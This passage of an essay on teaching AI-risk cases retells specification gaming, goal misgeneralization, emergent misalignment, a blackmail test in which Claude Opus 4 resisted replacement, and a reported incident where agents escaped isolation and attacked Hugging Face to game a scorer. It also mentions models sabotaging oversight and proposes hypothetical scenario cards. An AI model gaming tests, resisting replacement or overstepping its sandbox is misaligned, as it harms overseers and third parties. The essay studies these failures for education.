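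The boat race is a real case from a video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, learning to play CoastRunners. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gets a numerical reward for some of the results. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for making progress around it. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would be racing well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

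By April 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of similar behavior (*Specification gaming*, 2020). In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the block over instead.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that the researchers produced on purpose. In the game CoinRun, a character starts on the left of an obstacle course and gets a reward for reaching a coin. The researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

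The agent often collected the coin anyway, because the coin can lie in its path. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59 percent of the altered levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The paper describes a training method that made an agent go back for the coin.

Shah and colleagues reported another failure of this kind, one that no one had designed. An agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it could learn the order by following an expert partner. When researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe that it was losing points.

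### Three cases with language models

The more recent cases involve language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, recount how they fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, on coding tasks whose answers always contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers gave no warning of them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

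Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that further training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed emergent misalignment. But Dubiński and colleagues found that such training can hide the problem: even after 10,000 harmless examples, models that did well on the usual test questions could still misbehave when a question resembled a coding task. Dubiński's team also trained a model on recipes, 20 percent of them for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no bad answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but about 9 percent of its answers were bad when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

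Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a more dramatic test, and Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes its description. Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer after receiving emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it.

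The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was not staged. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some agents had accidentally received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

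The Decoder's earlier article, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had given the motive as stealing solutions to the test. So a newcomer who studied the case in July may have learned a different diagnosis from one who studied it in September. METR also left OpenAI's planned fixes out of its investigation.

| Case | Surface features | Causal pattern it usually illustrates | Origin | Missing parts of a worked example |
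|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | Factories, outer space, an unstoppable machine | A capable machine pursues a badly chosen goal, with catastrophic results | Imagined | How the mistake happened, and a usable solution |
| Boat race | A video game, a boat, targets | An agent earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure | Unplanned | A tested solution |
| CoinRun | A video game, a runner, a coin | Two goals fit the training, and the agent learns the wrong one | Staged | Little in the paper, but most of the steps in short retellings |
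| Emergent misalignment | Computer code, Nazis, bad advice | Narrow bad training changes behavior elsewhere | Staged training, surprising result | An agreed explanation, and a solution that holds up |
| Blackmail tests | An office, emails, an affair | A system uses harmful means when it faces replacement or an obstacle to its goal | Staged | A good response, and how to train a model to give it |
| Hugging Face incident | Hacking, a crowd of agents, a message board | Agents that can't pass a test honestly go after the scoring | Unplanned | A settled cause, and a solution |

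A case's origin limits what we can learn from it. An imagined case can show that a danger is conceivable, but not that it is real. A staged case shows that something can happen under conditions researchers chose, but not how often it happens under other conditions. Shah and colleagues make this point about their own examples, many of which they designed to show goal misgeneralization. Unplanned failures are better evidence that a problem arises in practice, though people tend to retell the most striking ones.

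The cases also differ in how much a newcomer has to know to follow them. Anyone can picture a boat going in circles, but the Hugging Face incident makes sense only to someone who knows roughly what a software test is and how an automated scorer could be fooled. As with the argument about the lynx, a reader can put so much effort into understanding the subject of the example that they miss its point.

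### The missing steps

A worked example teaches the reader to solve a problem, but most stock cases don't state one. The boat race story describes what the agent did, but not the problem a newcomer is meant to learn to solve. The newcomer might want to learn how to choose a reward that can't be gamed (a design problem) or how to find out what goal a trained agent is pursuing (a diagnosis problem).

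CoinRun comes closest to a complete worked example of diagnosis. We can reconstruct the steps from Langosco and colleagues' experiments:

1. In training, the agent reliably reaches the coin at the right-hand end. It might be heading for the coin, heading for the wall beside it, or simply moving right.
2. Put the coin somewhere else. The agent usually runs past it, so it isn't heading for the coin.
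3. Make the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, so it isn't heading for the wall either. The remaining explanation is that it has learned to move right.
4. To fix this, put the coin in random places during training. Doing so in just 2 percent of the levels helped a great deal, and doing it more often helped more.

Someone who has studied these steps could try the same method on another agent by listing the goals that fit its past behavior, then finding conditions in which those goals would lead to different actions. But people usually retell the case without the last two steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes two sentences to describe the training, the test with the moved coin, and the mistake. This illustrates the idea but gives a reader nothing to practice.

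OpenAI diagnoses the problem in the boat race but doesn't report testing a solution there. The company suggests having the agent imitate people, having people judge its play, or training it on many similar games so it can infer that finishing matters.

Here is a made-up worked example of how a designer might repair the reward. Suppose a boat that races properly hits 30 targets in two minutes, while a boat in the lagoon hits three every ten seconds.

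1. Ask what the reward pays for. It pays one point per target, and nothing for finishing.
2. Look for a way to earn more without finishing. Two minutes in the lagoon earns 12 × 3 = 36 points, and a proper race earns 30, so circling pays 20 percent more.
3. Pay for progress instead. Give the boat one point for each thirtieth of the course it gains, and take one away for each thirtieth it loses. A full race still earns 30 points, but a boat that goes in a circle ends up where it started and earns nothing.
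4. Check the new reward for other problems. A slow boat also earns 30 points, so the designer still needs to add a penalty for time.

Krakovna and colleagues give part of the theory behind the third step. Designers often add shaping rewards, which are small rewards on the way to a goal, and these can change which behavior scores best unless they are "potential-based." Roughly, a potential-based reward depends on the change in some measure of the agent's progress, so going in a circle adds nothing. Krakovna and colleagues present the boat as an example of badly designed shaping. In OpenAI's own account, though, the points came with the game, and the researchers mistakenly assumed that the score measured racing. Readers therefore learn to design shaping rewards more carefully from the first account, and to check what a convenient metric actually measures from the second.

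For most of the other cases, nobody can write the missing steps with this much confidence. Bostrom left out how to build a friendly machine because he didn't know, whereas a physics teacher leaves out a solution so that students will find it. The closest match in research on teaching is the erroneous example, which helps more when someone explains the error. In several of these cases, the explanation is still in doubt.

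### Four cases sorted two ways

Chi and colleagues' best evidence came from physics problems that varied the objects independently of the laws needed to solve them. We can do the same with stock cases by pairing each of two kinds of AI system with each of two causal patterns. The set of cards below is our own illustration and has not been tested.

| | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralization |
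|---|---|---|
| Game-playing agent | The boat race | CoinRun |
| Language model | A coding model that makes the tests pass without fixing the program | Emergent misalignment (disputed) |

In the coding case, suppose a program should add two numbers but has a bug, and the only automatic test checks that 2 + 3 gives 5. A model rewarded for passing the test could write a program that always answers 5.

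In specification gaming, as Krakovna and colleagues define it, the system satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In goal misgeneralization, as Shah and colleagues define it, the feedback during training is correct, but more than one goal fits it. Langosco and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by how well the system scores on the reward its designers gave it. A system that games its specification scores well, as the boat did when it outscored human players and the coding model does when it passes its test. A system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly when conditions change, as the CoinRun agent did whenever it ran past the coin.

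Here are the two ways to sort the set:

| | Pile 1 | Pile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By surface features | Boat race, CoinRun | Coding model, emergent misalignment |
| By causal pattern | Boat race, coding model | CoinRun, emergent misalignment |

The causal pattern matters to someone who wants to fix the problem. More varied levels wouldn't help the boat if every level still rewarded hitting targets, and a better reward wouldn't help the CoinRun agent, because its reward was already right. The first sort is easy to make because both games have a character that collects things for points and both language-model cases are about computer code. But the two games are like the slide and force problems, which look nearly identical but need different methods.

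The fourth case, emergent misalignment, is the hardest to place. Shah and colleagues' definition requires correct feedback in training, and answers full of security flaws are hardly correct feedback for a helpful assistant. To fit the case to that definition, we would have to treat the insecure code as the intended lesson and its spread to other conversations as the mistake. The case fits more easily under the looser definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which a model draws incorrect general lessons from its training data.

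Researchers also disagree about whether the model has acquired anything like a goal. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside the model that seemed to correspond to a "toxic persona." Strengthening these patterns made a normal model misbehave, and weakening them made a misaligned one behave better. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the comparison to a change of persona. In their experiments, the closer a question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the more evil the answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. If they are right, looking for one goal behind all the bad answers may be a mistake.

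The other placements are more secure but still open to dispute. Krakovna and colleagues define "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment. On that definition, always putting the coin on the right is a flaw in the specification, and CoinRun belongs in the first column. (Four of them later helped write the 2022 paper with Shah, which separates the two patterns.) The coding case may also partly belong in the second column. When Wang and colleagues studied models trained to cheat on real coding tasks, they found no broad misalignment, but the models did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The cheating is specification gaming, but the new deception looks more like a lesson the models generalized too broadly.

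A researcher who wanted a less disputed fourth card could use an experiment by Shah and colleagues. They showed a language model ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6 after asking the user for the two unknown values. They then gave the model expressions with different numbers of unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has none, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. The ten dialogues were correct, but they were consistent with both "ask for what you don't know" and "always ask something first." This example fits the definition well, but it is not a stock case and is unlikely to alarm anyone.

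Sometimes the story doesn't contain enough information to sort a case. Shah and colleagues describe the language model InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. If it had seen few harmful questions in training, it may have learned to be informative in every situation, which would be goal misgeneralization. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded this kind of answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of the developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues did not classify the case. A physics problem contains everything a student needs to choose a law, but a reader of an AI case may need to know what happened in training, which only the company may know.

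### What newcomers read

Introductory courses have mostly taught specification gaming before goal misgeneralization. In an early syllabus, *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, the core readings on misaligned goals began with Krakovna and colleagues' article, which includes the boat race. Students then read an argument that an agent trained on the right reward could still learn the wrong goal, and then Bostrom's 2014 argument that almost any goal would lead a powerful machine to seek survival and resources.

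BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, taught the two patterns separately. Its *AI Alignment (2023)* course covered reward misspecification in one unit and goal misgeneralization in the next, with exercises for each. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, follows a similar order, covering "outer alignment" (matching the reward to what designers want) before "inner alignment" (matching the learned goal to the reward). The summer version kept this order.

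BlueDot Impact's newer course, *Technical AI Safety*, spends less of its outline on the distinction. It has a single opening unit on the technical challenge, then moves on to training safer models, detecting danger and understanding how AI works. The readings listed in *Unit 1* begin with a definition of alignment, a reading on specification gaming and one on why alignment could be hard. Next are "Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking," about newer systems that game their rewards, and a reading about an AI disaster. None of these titles mentions goal misgeneralization, though the readings may still cover it.

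So teachers have often sorted the cases for their students by putting those with the same causal pattern in the same week. That makes it easy to compare the boat with a coding model. The boat and CoinRun are the pair that looks most alike, but students have to look back to an earlier week to compare them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does put the two patterns side by side. Its example of a badly specified goal is an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, without making the answers any better. Its example of goal misgeneralization is CoinRun. But these cases are at opposite corners of the two-by-two set, so they differ in both surface features and cause. A reader could tell them apart just by seeing that only one involves a game, and never notice the difference in cause.

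The public outlines of these courses list only topics and readings, so they don't show whether anyone asks students to compare cases. One teaching version of the boat race, Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), includes discussion questions about which methods could bring the agent's behavior into line with what people want, and what the case suggests about self-driving cars, robots and resource management. To answer the second question, students have to come up with the other case themselves.

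## What do the findings predict about newcomers to AI risk?

Experiments with hawks, tumors and algebra don't directly show how people learn from AI risk cases such as the boat in a video game. Any prediction about newcomers to AI risk assumes that some feature of the original experiment carries over, and that assumption is often the weakest part of the prediction. The confidence ratings in the table below are judgments, rather than calculations, of the chance that a well-run study would support each prediction. High means about 80 percent or more, medium means about 60 to 80 percent, and low means not much better than even.

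| | Prediction | Result that would count against it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newcomers group cases by setting, such as games, chatbots or science fiction | They group cases by causal pattern at least as much as by setting | Medium |
| 2 | Newcomers who can retell a case often don't think of it when a new system shows the same pattern | Most bring up the case without a hint | High |
| 3 | Comparing two unlike cases helps more than reading both | People who compared the cases do no better on a new one than people who read them separately | Medium |
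| 4 | One vivid case narrows the failures that newcomers look for | They list as many kinds of failure as people who read no case | Low |
| 5 | The worked-example benefit is weaker when a case has no solution steps | People who read short retellings diagnose a new system as well as people who spent the same time on the steps | Medium |
| 6 | Basic cases stop helping people who already know machine learning, and may hinder them | They gain as much from the cases as newcomers do | Medium for "stop helping," low for "hinder" |

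### Grouping cases by setting

The novices in *Causal Systems Categories* sorted mainly by field, and most of the physics novices in 1981 put the two slope problems together. Applying these findings to AI risk assumes that newcomers notice a video game or a chatbot as readily as physics novices notice a slope, and that nobody has taught them other categories. People who take a course often learn the categories first. For example, a student who meets the boat race in a unit on specification gaming already knows the name of the pattern. Mason and Singh's students also varied a great deal, and the choice of cards can change the result, so the findings predict only a tendency among newcomers.

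Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides a little direct evidence. It describes focus groups that a message-testing firm held in July and August 2026. Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident. When they heard about it, they brought up films and shows such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*. That looks like reminding by setting, but the firm's script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood.

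Some of those films are also better matches than others. In *2001*, a ship's computer kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, which partly resembles the blackmail tests. In *Maximum Overdrive*, machines start killing people after the earth passes through a comet's tail, which explains nothing about AI. The memo doesn't report why anyone thought of a particular film, so we can't tell which kind of similarity brought it to mind.

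### The boat race and the Hugging Face incident

Someone who knows the boat race and no other stock case will probably not think of it when reading about the Hugging Face incident, because the news story has hacking and a secret message board in it, but no boat, game or lagoon. Similarly, most of Gick and Holyoak's students remembered the general's story well but didn't use it until someone told them it might help.

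If someone suggests the boat race, the reader can work out a good part of the mapping:

1. The boat's score corresponds to the agents' result on the test.
2. Racing well corresponds to finding security flaws in the way the test intended.
3. The lagoon corresponds to any way of passing without doing the task, which would explain the agents' interest in the automated scorer.
4. Some things don't match. The boat found the lagoon by trial and error during training, and it could have finished the race, while some of the agents had impossible tasks and went looking for a way to pass.

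The incident involved impossible tasks and a failure to keep the agents apart, and the boat race has nothing like either. A reader who skips the last step might overlook these differences and decide that a better scorer alone would have prevented the attack.

This prediction also assumes that the two cases look different enough for newcomers to miss the connection. Both involve AI and a score, and a newcomer may know only a handful of AI cases, so the word "AI" could be enough to bring the boat to mind. That would make the boat easier to recall than the general. Confidence in the prediction is still high because it requires only that people often miss the connection, as they did in most of the experiments where the source and target looked different.

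Failures in the AI industry repeat themselves. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, point out that Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas in 2015 and Meta's labeled videos of Black men as primates in 2021. They think developers mostly don't know enough about past failures. But Meta's developers may well have known about Google's mistake but not thought of it while working on videos, or thought of it but failed to prevent a repeat. If they knew but didn't think of it, practice at noticing when a past failure is relevant would help more than learning about more failures.

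### The boat race and the bank

In 2016, US regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Here is how someone might line up that case with the boat race:

| The boat race | Wells Fargo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers wanted the boat to race well | Managers wanted customers to use more of the bank's services | A purpose |
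| The boat got points for hitting targets | Employees got credit for opening accounts | A measure that usually goes with the purpose |
| It circled in a lagoon | They opened accounts without permission | A way to raise the measure without serving the purpose |
| The score was high, but the boat didn't finish | Sales looked good, but some customers paid fees for accounts they didn't want | The measure looks good while the purpose suffers |
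| (Nothing) | Employees feared for their jobs | (Nothing) |
| (Nothing) | Employees hid what they were doing | (Nothing) |

The word "target" could mislead a beginner. The targets in the game are things the boat hits for points, so they correspond to the accounts. A sales target is a quota, and the boat had no quota. A beginner who matches the game's targets to sales targets because they share a word will get the rest of the table wrong, or at least find it confusing.

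Comparing Wells Fargo with the boat gives newcomers a usable schema: they learn to look for ways that someone rewarded for a measure could raise it without serving its purpose. The schema leaves out the fear of missing a quota, because the boat was under no such pressure, so it is less useful to anyone who later reads about agents with impossible tasks. Comparing Wells Fargo with the Hugging Face incident would keep the pressure but might leave out something else.

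The evidence for comparing cases includes a finding that consultants negotiated better after comparing two cases than after describing each one separately. Applying this to newcomers assumes that they understand sales targets well enough that the bank example needs no explanation of its own, and that the same pattern is at work in the bank and boat cases. The bank employees knew they were breaking the rules, while the program steering the boat had no concept of a race. This difference matters little for spotting a bad measure, but it matters for fixing one, because a manager can deter employees by threatening to fire them, which wouldn't work on the program.

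Comparing cases would very likely help newcomers on a test in the same session, but Catrambone and Holyoak found that the benefit of a general comparison soon faded. For the benefit to last, newcomers would probably need more detailed questions, such as "What were the researchers supposed to learn from the score?" and "What would a manager who saw only the sales figures have believed?"

### Looking for one kind of failure

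After reading about the general's attack, hardly any of Gick and Holyoak's students suggested protecting the healthy tissue. Similarly, someone who knows only the paperclip maximizer might ask whether every new system could take over the world but overlook the possibility that it is cheating on its tests.

This prediction assumes that a story about a failure narrows a search for failures just as a story with a solution narrows a search for solutions. That is doubtful, because the students may have stopped looking once they had a good answer. Someone checking a system for faults has more reason to keep looking, since finding one fault doesn't rule out others.

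One body of evidence counts against a broad version of the prediction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, in which frightening stories about extinction didn't seem to reduce people's concern about present-day problems such as bias. But the prediction is about whether people think to check for bias, which they may not do even if they are concerned about it.

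Feffer and colleagues found something closer to the predicted effect. They had a graduate class explore the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 400 cases where AI caused harm or nearly did. Thirty students answered questionnaires before and after. Afterward, more of them chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value to address, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Feffer and colleagues suspect that the database's many car accidents and reports of data misuse caused the shift. But students also had new worries, including one about entertainment venues using facial recognition to keep lawyers out. Browsing many cases may have widened the range of problems they look for, even if a single case would have narrowed it.

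### Cases with no steps to follow

A case that ends with the failure leaves beginners to find the solution steps themselves. A newcomer can retell the mistake after reading two sentences about CoinRun, but studying the whole diagnosis, including the test with the permeable wall, should make them better at working out what another agent has learned.

That assumes diagnosis has steps that carry over from one system to another. The assumption is reasonable, because examples can teach rules of thumb in subjects such as law. In a fair test, the other group would spend the same amount of time reading more retellings, since extra time could otherwise explain the difference.

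Teaching materials often leave the steps out. According to *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026), an introductory course in spring 2026 used *Universal Paperclips* as its first assignment. In this browser game, the player runs a paperclip business as an AI and ends up turning the universe into paperclips. The game is memorable, but it gives people practice at maximizing paperclips, not at designing or checking a machine that maximizes them.

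In the class that Feffer and colleagues studied, each student picked an incident and answered six questions about it: where the story came from, which field it belonged to, what the concern was, who was responsible, who was harmed, and how the problem was addressed. None of the questions was about what caused the failure. The last question could lead students to describe a solution, but many incidents had none to report. One student wrote that there were a lot of issues, "but none of them are really resolved."

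### People who already know machine learning

Worked examples stopped helping the mechanical trades apprentices once they had enough experience, and eventually got in their way. Predicting the same pattern for AI risk assumes that people who know machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, already know what the stock cases teach, which is doubtful.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 9 percent of them safety researchers. Only 2 percent knew nothing about logistic regression, a basic statistical method, beyond the name at most. For the alignment problem the figure was 33 percent. For instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek things like survival and resources, it was 63 percent. (The abstract says that only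 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.)

A machine learning engineer may need no explanation of rewards or training and still be a beginner at the idea the paperclip maximizer is meant to illustrate. Examples still helped the more advanced law students, who may have been in a similar position. An engineer will most likely find part of a basic case redundant and part of it useful. The redundant part might waste some time, but it is a weak reason to expect harm.

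For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (Gates and Burns, 2022), 28 researchers who had written machine learning papers rated introductions to AI safety. They tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field and to dislike philosophical ones. They rated how much they liked, agreed with and felt informed by each piece, but were not tested on what they had learned. In the comments, one reader pointed out that the top-rated piece, a series of blog posts by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, contains little about AI risk.

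Background may also have mattered in the class with the incident database. Afterward, five of the ten students with earlier training in AI ethics chose accountability as the most urgent value, compared with one of the other 20. The trained students may have noticed more in the same cases, or they may have had different priorities to begin with.

### What courses have measured

Most evaluations of AI courses ask students about their own progress. In *We Are AI* (2025), a responsible AI course for people without a technical background, 12 participants in one group and 18 in another rated their understanding before and after. The averages rose from about 4 out of 10 to about 6, though most participants still called their understanding of algorithms fuzzy or moderate. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) asked students how confident they were, and warns that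 without a control group the answers can't show that the course worked. In ratings published by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (2025), 66 percent of the 35 students who gave a course on AI alignment an overall rating called it excellent.

Satisfied students may have learned a lot, but these ratings can't show it. A good story about a boat is even easier to follow than an algebra solution, so students may well overestimate how much they learned from the story.

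Projects show more of what students can do. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reports that half the participants in a BlueDot Impact course completed a project, and that reviewers rated 56 percent of the projects as high quality. About 28 percent of participants therefore produced a high-quality project, compared with about 15 percent in the March course. Some could presumably have done so before enrolling, and a project on a topic of the student's choice doesn't show whether the student would recognize a familiar failure in an unfamiliar system.

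The class that used the incident database came closest. After the individual exercise, teams of four had to find a recent AI incident that wasn't in the database, which takes some ability to recognize new cases. But the students knew they were looking for AI failures, any kind of failure counted, and they could browse the database for ideas. The study also had no control group, and two of its three researchers were on the teaching staff.

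As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested transfer in newcomers to AI risk. Researchers would have to teach people a case, give them a different system with the same causal pattern, and see whether they notice the shared pattern.

### Being persuaded and understanding

There is much more research on whether a text about AI risk changes people's opinions than on whether it improves their understanding. People's opinions may not reflect what they understand. A person can start to fear AI without being able to describe one way it could fail, or understand CoinRun perfectly and not be worried.

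People who know the least about AI risk may change their opinions the most. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, before and after about an hour of talk and questions. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The average rise was 12 percentage points. Their confidence in their estimates also rose more than the whole audience's did. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

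The rise in confidence may reflect greater clarity, as Kestin and Soares suggest, but nobody asked the audience to explain anything. An hour with a good speaker can make people feel they understand more than they do. These people had also chosen to attend a talk with that title, so they may have been unusually receptive.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gives a stronger reason not to treat persuasion as understanding. In this informal poll, each American respondent read one of eleven short texts presented as arguments that AI might threaten humanity. One was a decoy that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and readers found it the third most compelling. It did badly at raising their estimates of the risk, so their responses weren't entirely random, but they clearly didn't use "compelling" to mean that the argument supported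 its conclusion.

Risk estimates are also an imperfect measure of learning. In an early round of the poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In the main round, without counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them. Someone who learns an argument along with its weak points may understand it better and worry less.

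One experiment did check that people had taken in what they read. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) excluded anyone who scored less than seven out of nine on a quiz about the articles. Of the 100 people assigned to read about catastrophic risks from AI, 97 passed, and their views changed substantially. But a quiz right after an article mostly tests whether people remember it. Gick and Holyoak's students would have passed a quiz on the general's story, but most still couldn't solve the doctor's problem without a hint.

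Real incidents may persuade people better than warnings from famous people. In their first round, the Engagious focus groups heard that the heads of AI companies were worried, which did little to convince conservatives. In the second round, the story of the Hugging Face incident replaced those warnings and had what the firm calls a sizable effect. AI Impacts likewise found that the argument from expert opinion did worst. Engagious gives no group sizes, though, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds.

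A case that persuades people isn't necessarily a good one to teach with. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk the least. But a story about someone who loses a job to AI can be true and moving without showing any way that an AI system malfunctions. *Effective AI Outreach* reports that 79 percent of participants in a pilot said they were more concerned after an average of three minutes with the material, less time than van Gog and colleagues allowed for a single circuit.

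Experts' views may be harder to change. In Field's survey, people each read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and the passages barely affected their views. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. Field also found that people who knew more of the subject's terms were somewhat more concerned, and suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Alternatively, people who are already concerned may read more about it.

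### A test with 12 cases

To test the predictions about newcomers, researchers could start with a set of cases that crosses three settings with four mechanisms, or causal patterns. Here is an illustrative set that nobody has tried out:

| Mechanism | Video game | Chatbot | Spaceship story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores well without serving the purpose | A racing boat keeps hitting the same targets and never finishes | A help-desk chatbot that gets credit for closing requests closes them without answering | A computer that must reduce oxygen alarms turns the alarms off |
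| Learns a goal that only fits its training | A runner that always found the coin on the right runs past a coin in the middle | A chatbot trained only on complaints offers a refund to someone who wrote to say thank you | An autopilot trained at docks with red lights steers toward a red star |
| Uses harmful means to remove an obstacle | A guard with orders to hold a bridge locks out a teammate who might call it away | An assistant with orders to send a report deletes the email that would cancel it | A computer with orders to reach Saturn locks up a crew that wants to turn back |
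| Behaves well only when someone is checking | A player follows the rules only in matches with a referee | A chatbot answers carefully only when a question looks like a test | A cargo robot obeys the weight limit only on inspection days |

Participants would get the cases on shuffled cards, without the headings, and group the ones they think need similar fixes. The 12 cards form 66 possible pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2). Of these, 18 pairs (27 percent) share a setting, since each of the three settings has four cases and so six pairs. Another 12 pairs (18 percent) share a mechanism, since each of the four mechanisms has three cases and so three pairs, and no pair shares both.

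To score a sort, count the pairs that end up in the same pile. Suppose someone makes these four piles:

- all four game cases (six pairs, all with the same setting)
- the first three chatbot cases (three pairs, all with the same setting)
- the last chatbot case with the first and last spaceship cases (one pair with the same setting, one with the same mechanism, and one with neither)
- the other two spaceship cases (one pair with the same setting)

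Of the 13 pairs, 11 (85 percent) share a setting, compared with 27 percent expected by chance, and one (8 percent) shares a mechanism, compared with 18 percent expected by chance. This person is therefore sorting by setting. The chance rates are the same whether someone makes a few large piles or many small ones, which avoids part of the problem Wolf and colleagues had with stackers and spreaders, although small piles give a noisier score.

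The sort tests only the first prediction. For the others, the researchers would randomly assign people, before they sort, to read several cases separately, compare the same cases in pairs, study them alongside the steps of a diagnosis, or read something unrelated. Another group could read one vivid case and then list every way a new system might fail. Repeating the study with machine learning students would test the sixth prediction.

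A week later, in what looks like a different study, everyone would get a problem from a new setting. For example, a warehouse has put an AI system in charge of reducing late deliveries, and late deliveries fall but complaints rise. The researchers would ask people what they would check first. A good answer is that the system may be lowering the number without getting more orders delivered on time, such as by canceling orders that are about to be late. The researchers would then ask whether anything people read the week before could help, and let them answer again. People who improve after this hint had remembered something useful but hadn't thought to use it. People who still can't answer either forgot the cases or can't see how they apply to the warehouse.

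The groups would have to be larger than in most of the experiments on analogy. Among the consultants, comparing cases raised the share of contingent contracts from 33 to 59 percent. If it raised the share of good answers by the same amount, a study would need about 57 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A rise from 10 to 20 percent is more realistic for a delayed test without a hint, and would take about 200 per group. Specialists would also have to agree beforehand on which mechanism each case illustrates.

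## Whose sorting is the standard when experts disagree?

Researchers can't score the 12 cards by mechanism without an answer key, and specialists in AI risk may not agree on one. Teachers have the same problem. Suppose that before a course, a newcomer groups the boat race with CoinRun, and afterward she groups it with the cheating coding model. Her piles now look more like a safety researcher's, but she may have learned something about how AI systems fail or only which cases her teachers put together.

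Written out, the objection goes like this:

1. The physics studies judged novices against laws that every physicist accepts.
2. Sorting by those laws is a sign of insight because the laws work. Anyone can use them to calculate a speed and then measure it.
3. Specialists in AI risk don't all accept the same categories, and often nobody has a measurement that would show who is right.
4. So a newcomer who comes to sort cases as a safety researcher does may have gained insight, or may only have adopted a framework. Her piles look the same either way.

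Physicists disagreed about a few cards too, but they could settle most such disputes by solving the problem. Disagreements about AI are harder to settle, even over the most familiar cases. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), accept that the boat went in circles for points, but they expect real-world agents built that way to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous." In response to the paperclip maximizer, they describe a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it steals them, they argue, people will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gives it real power. Bostrom's story is about what a superintelligent machine would do, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a machine would get past its early tests, so a newcomer can't find out who is right by studying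 the story more closely.

### Seeing one problem as another

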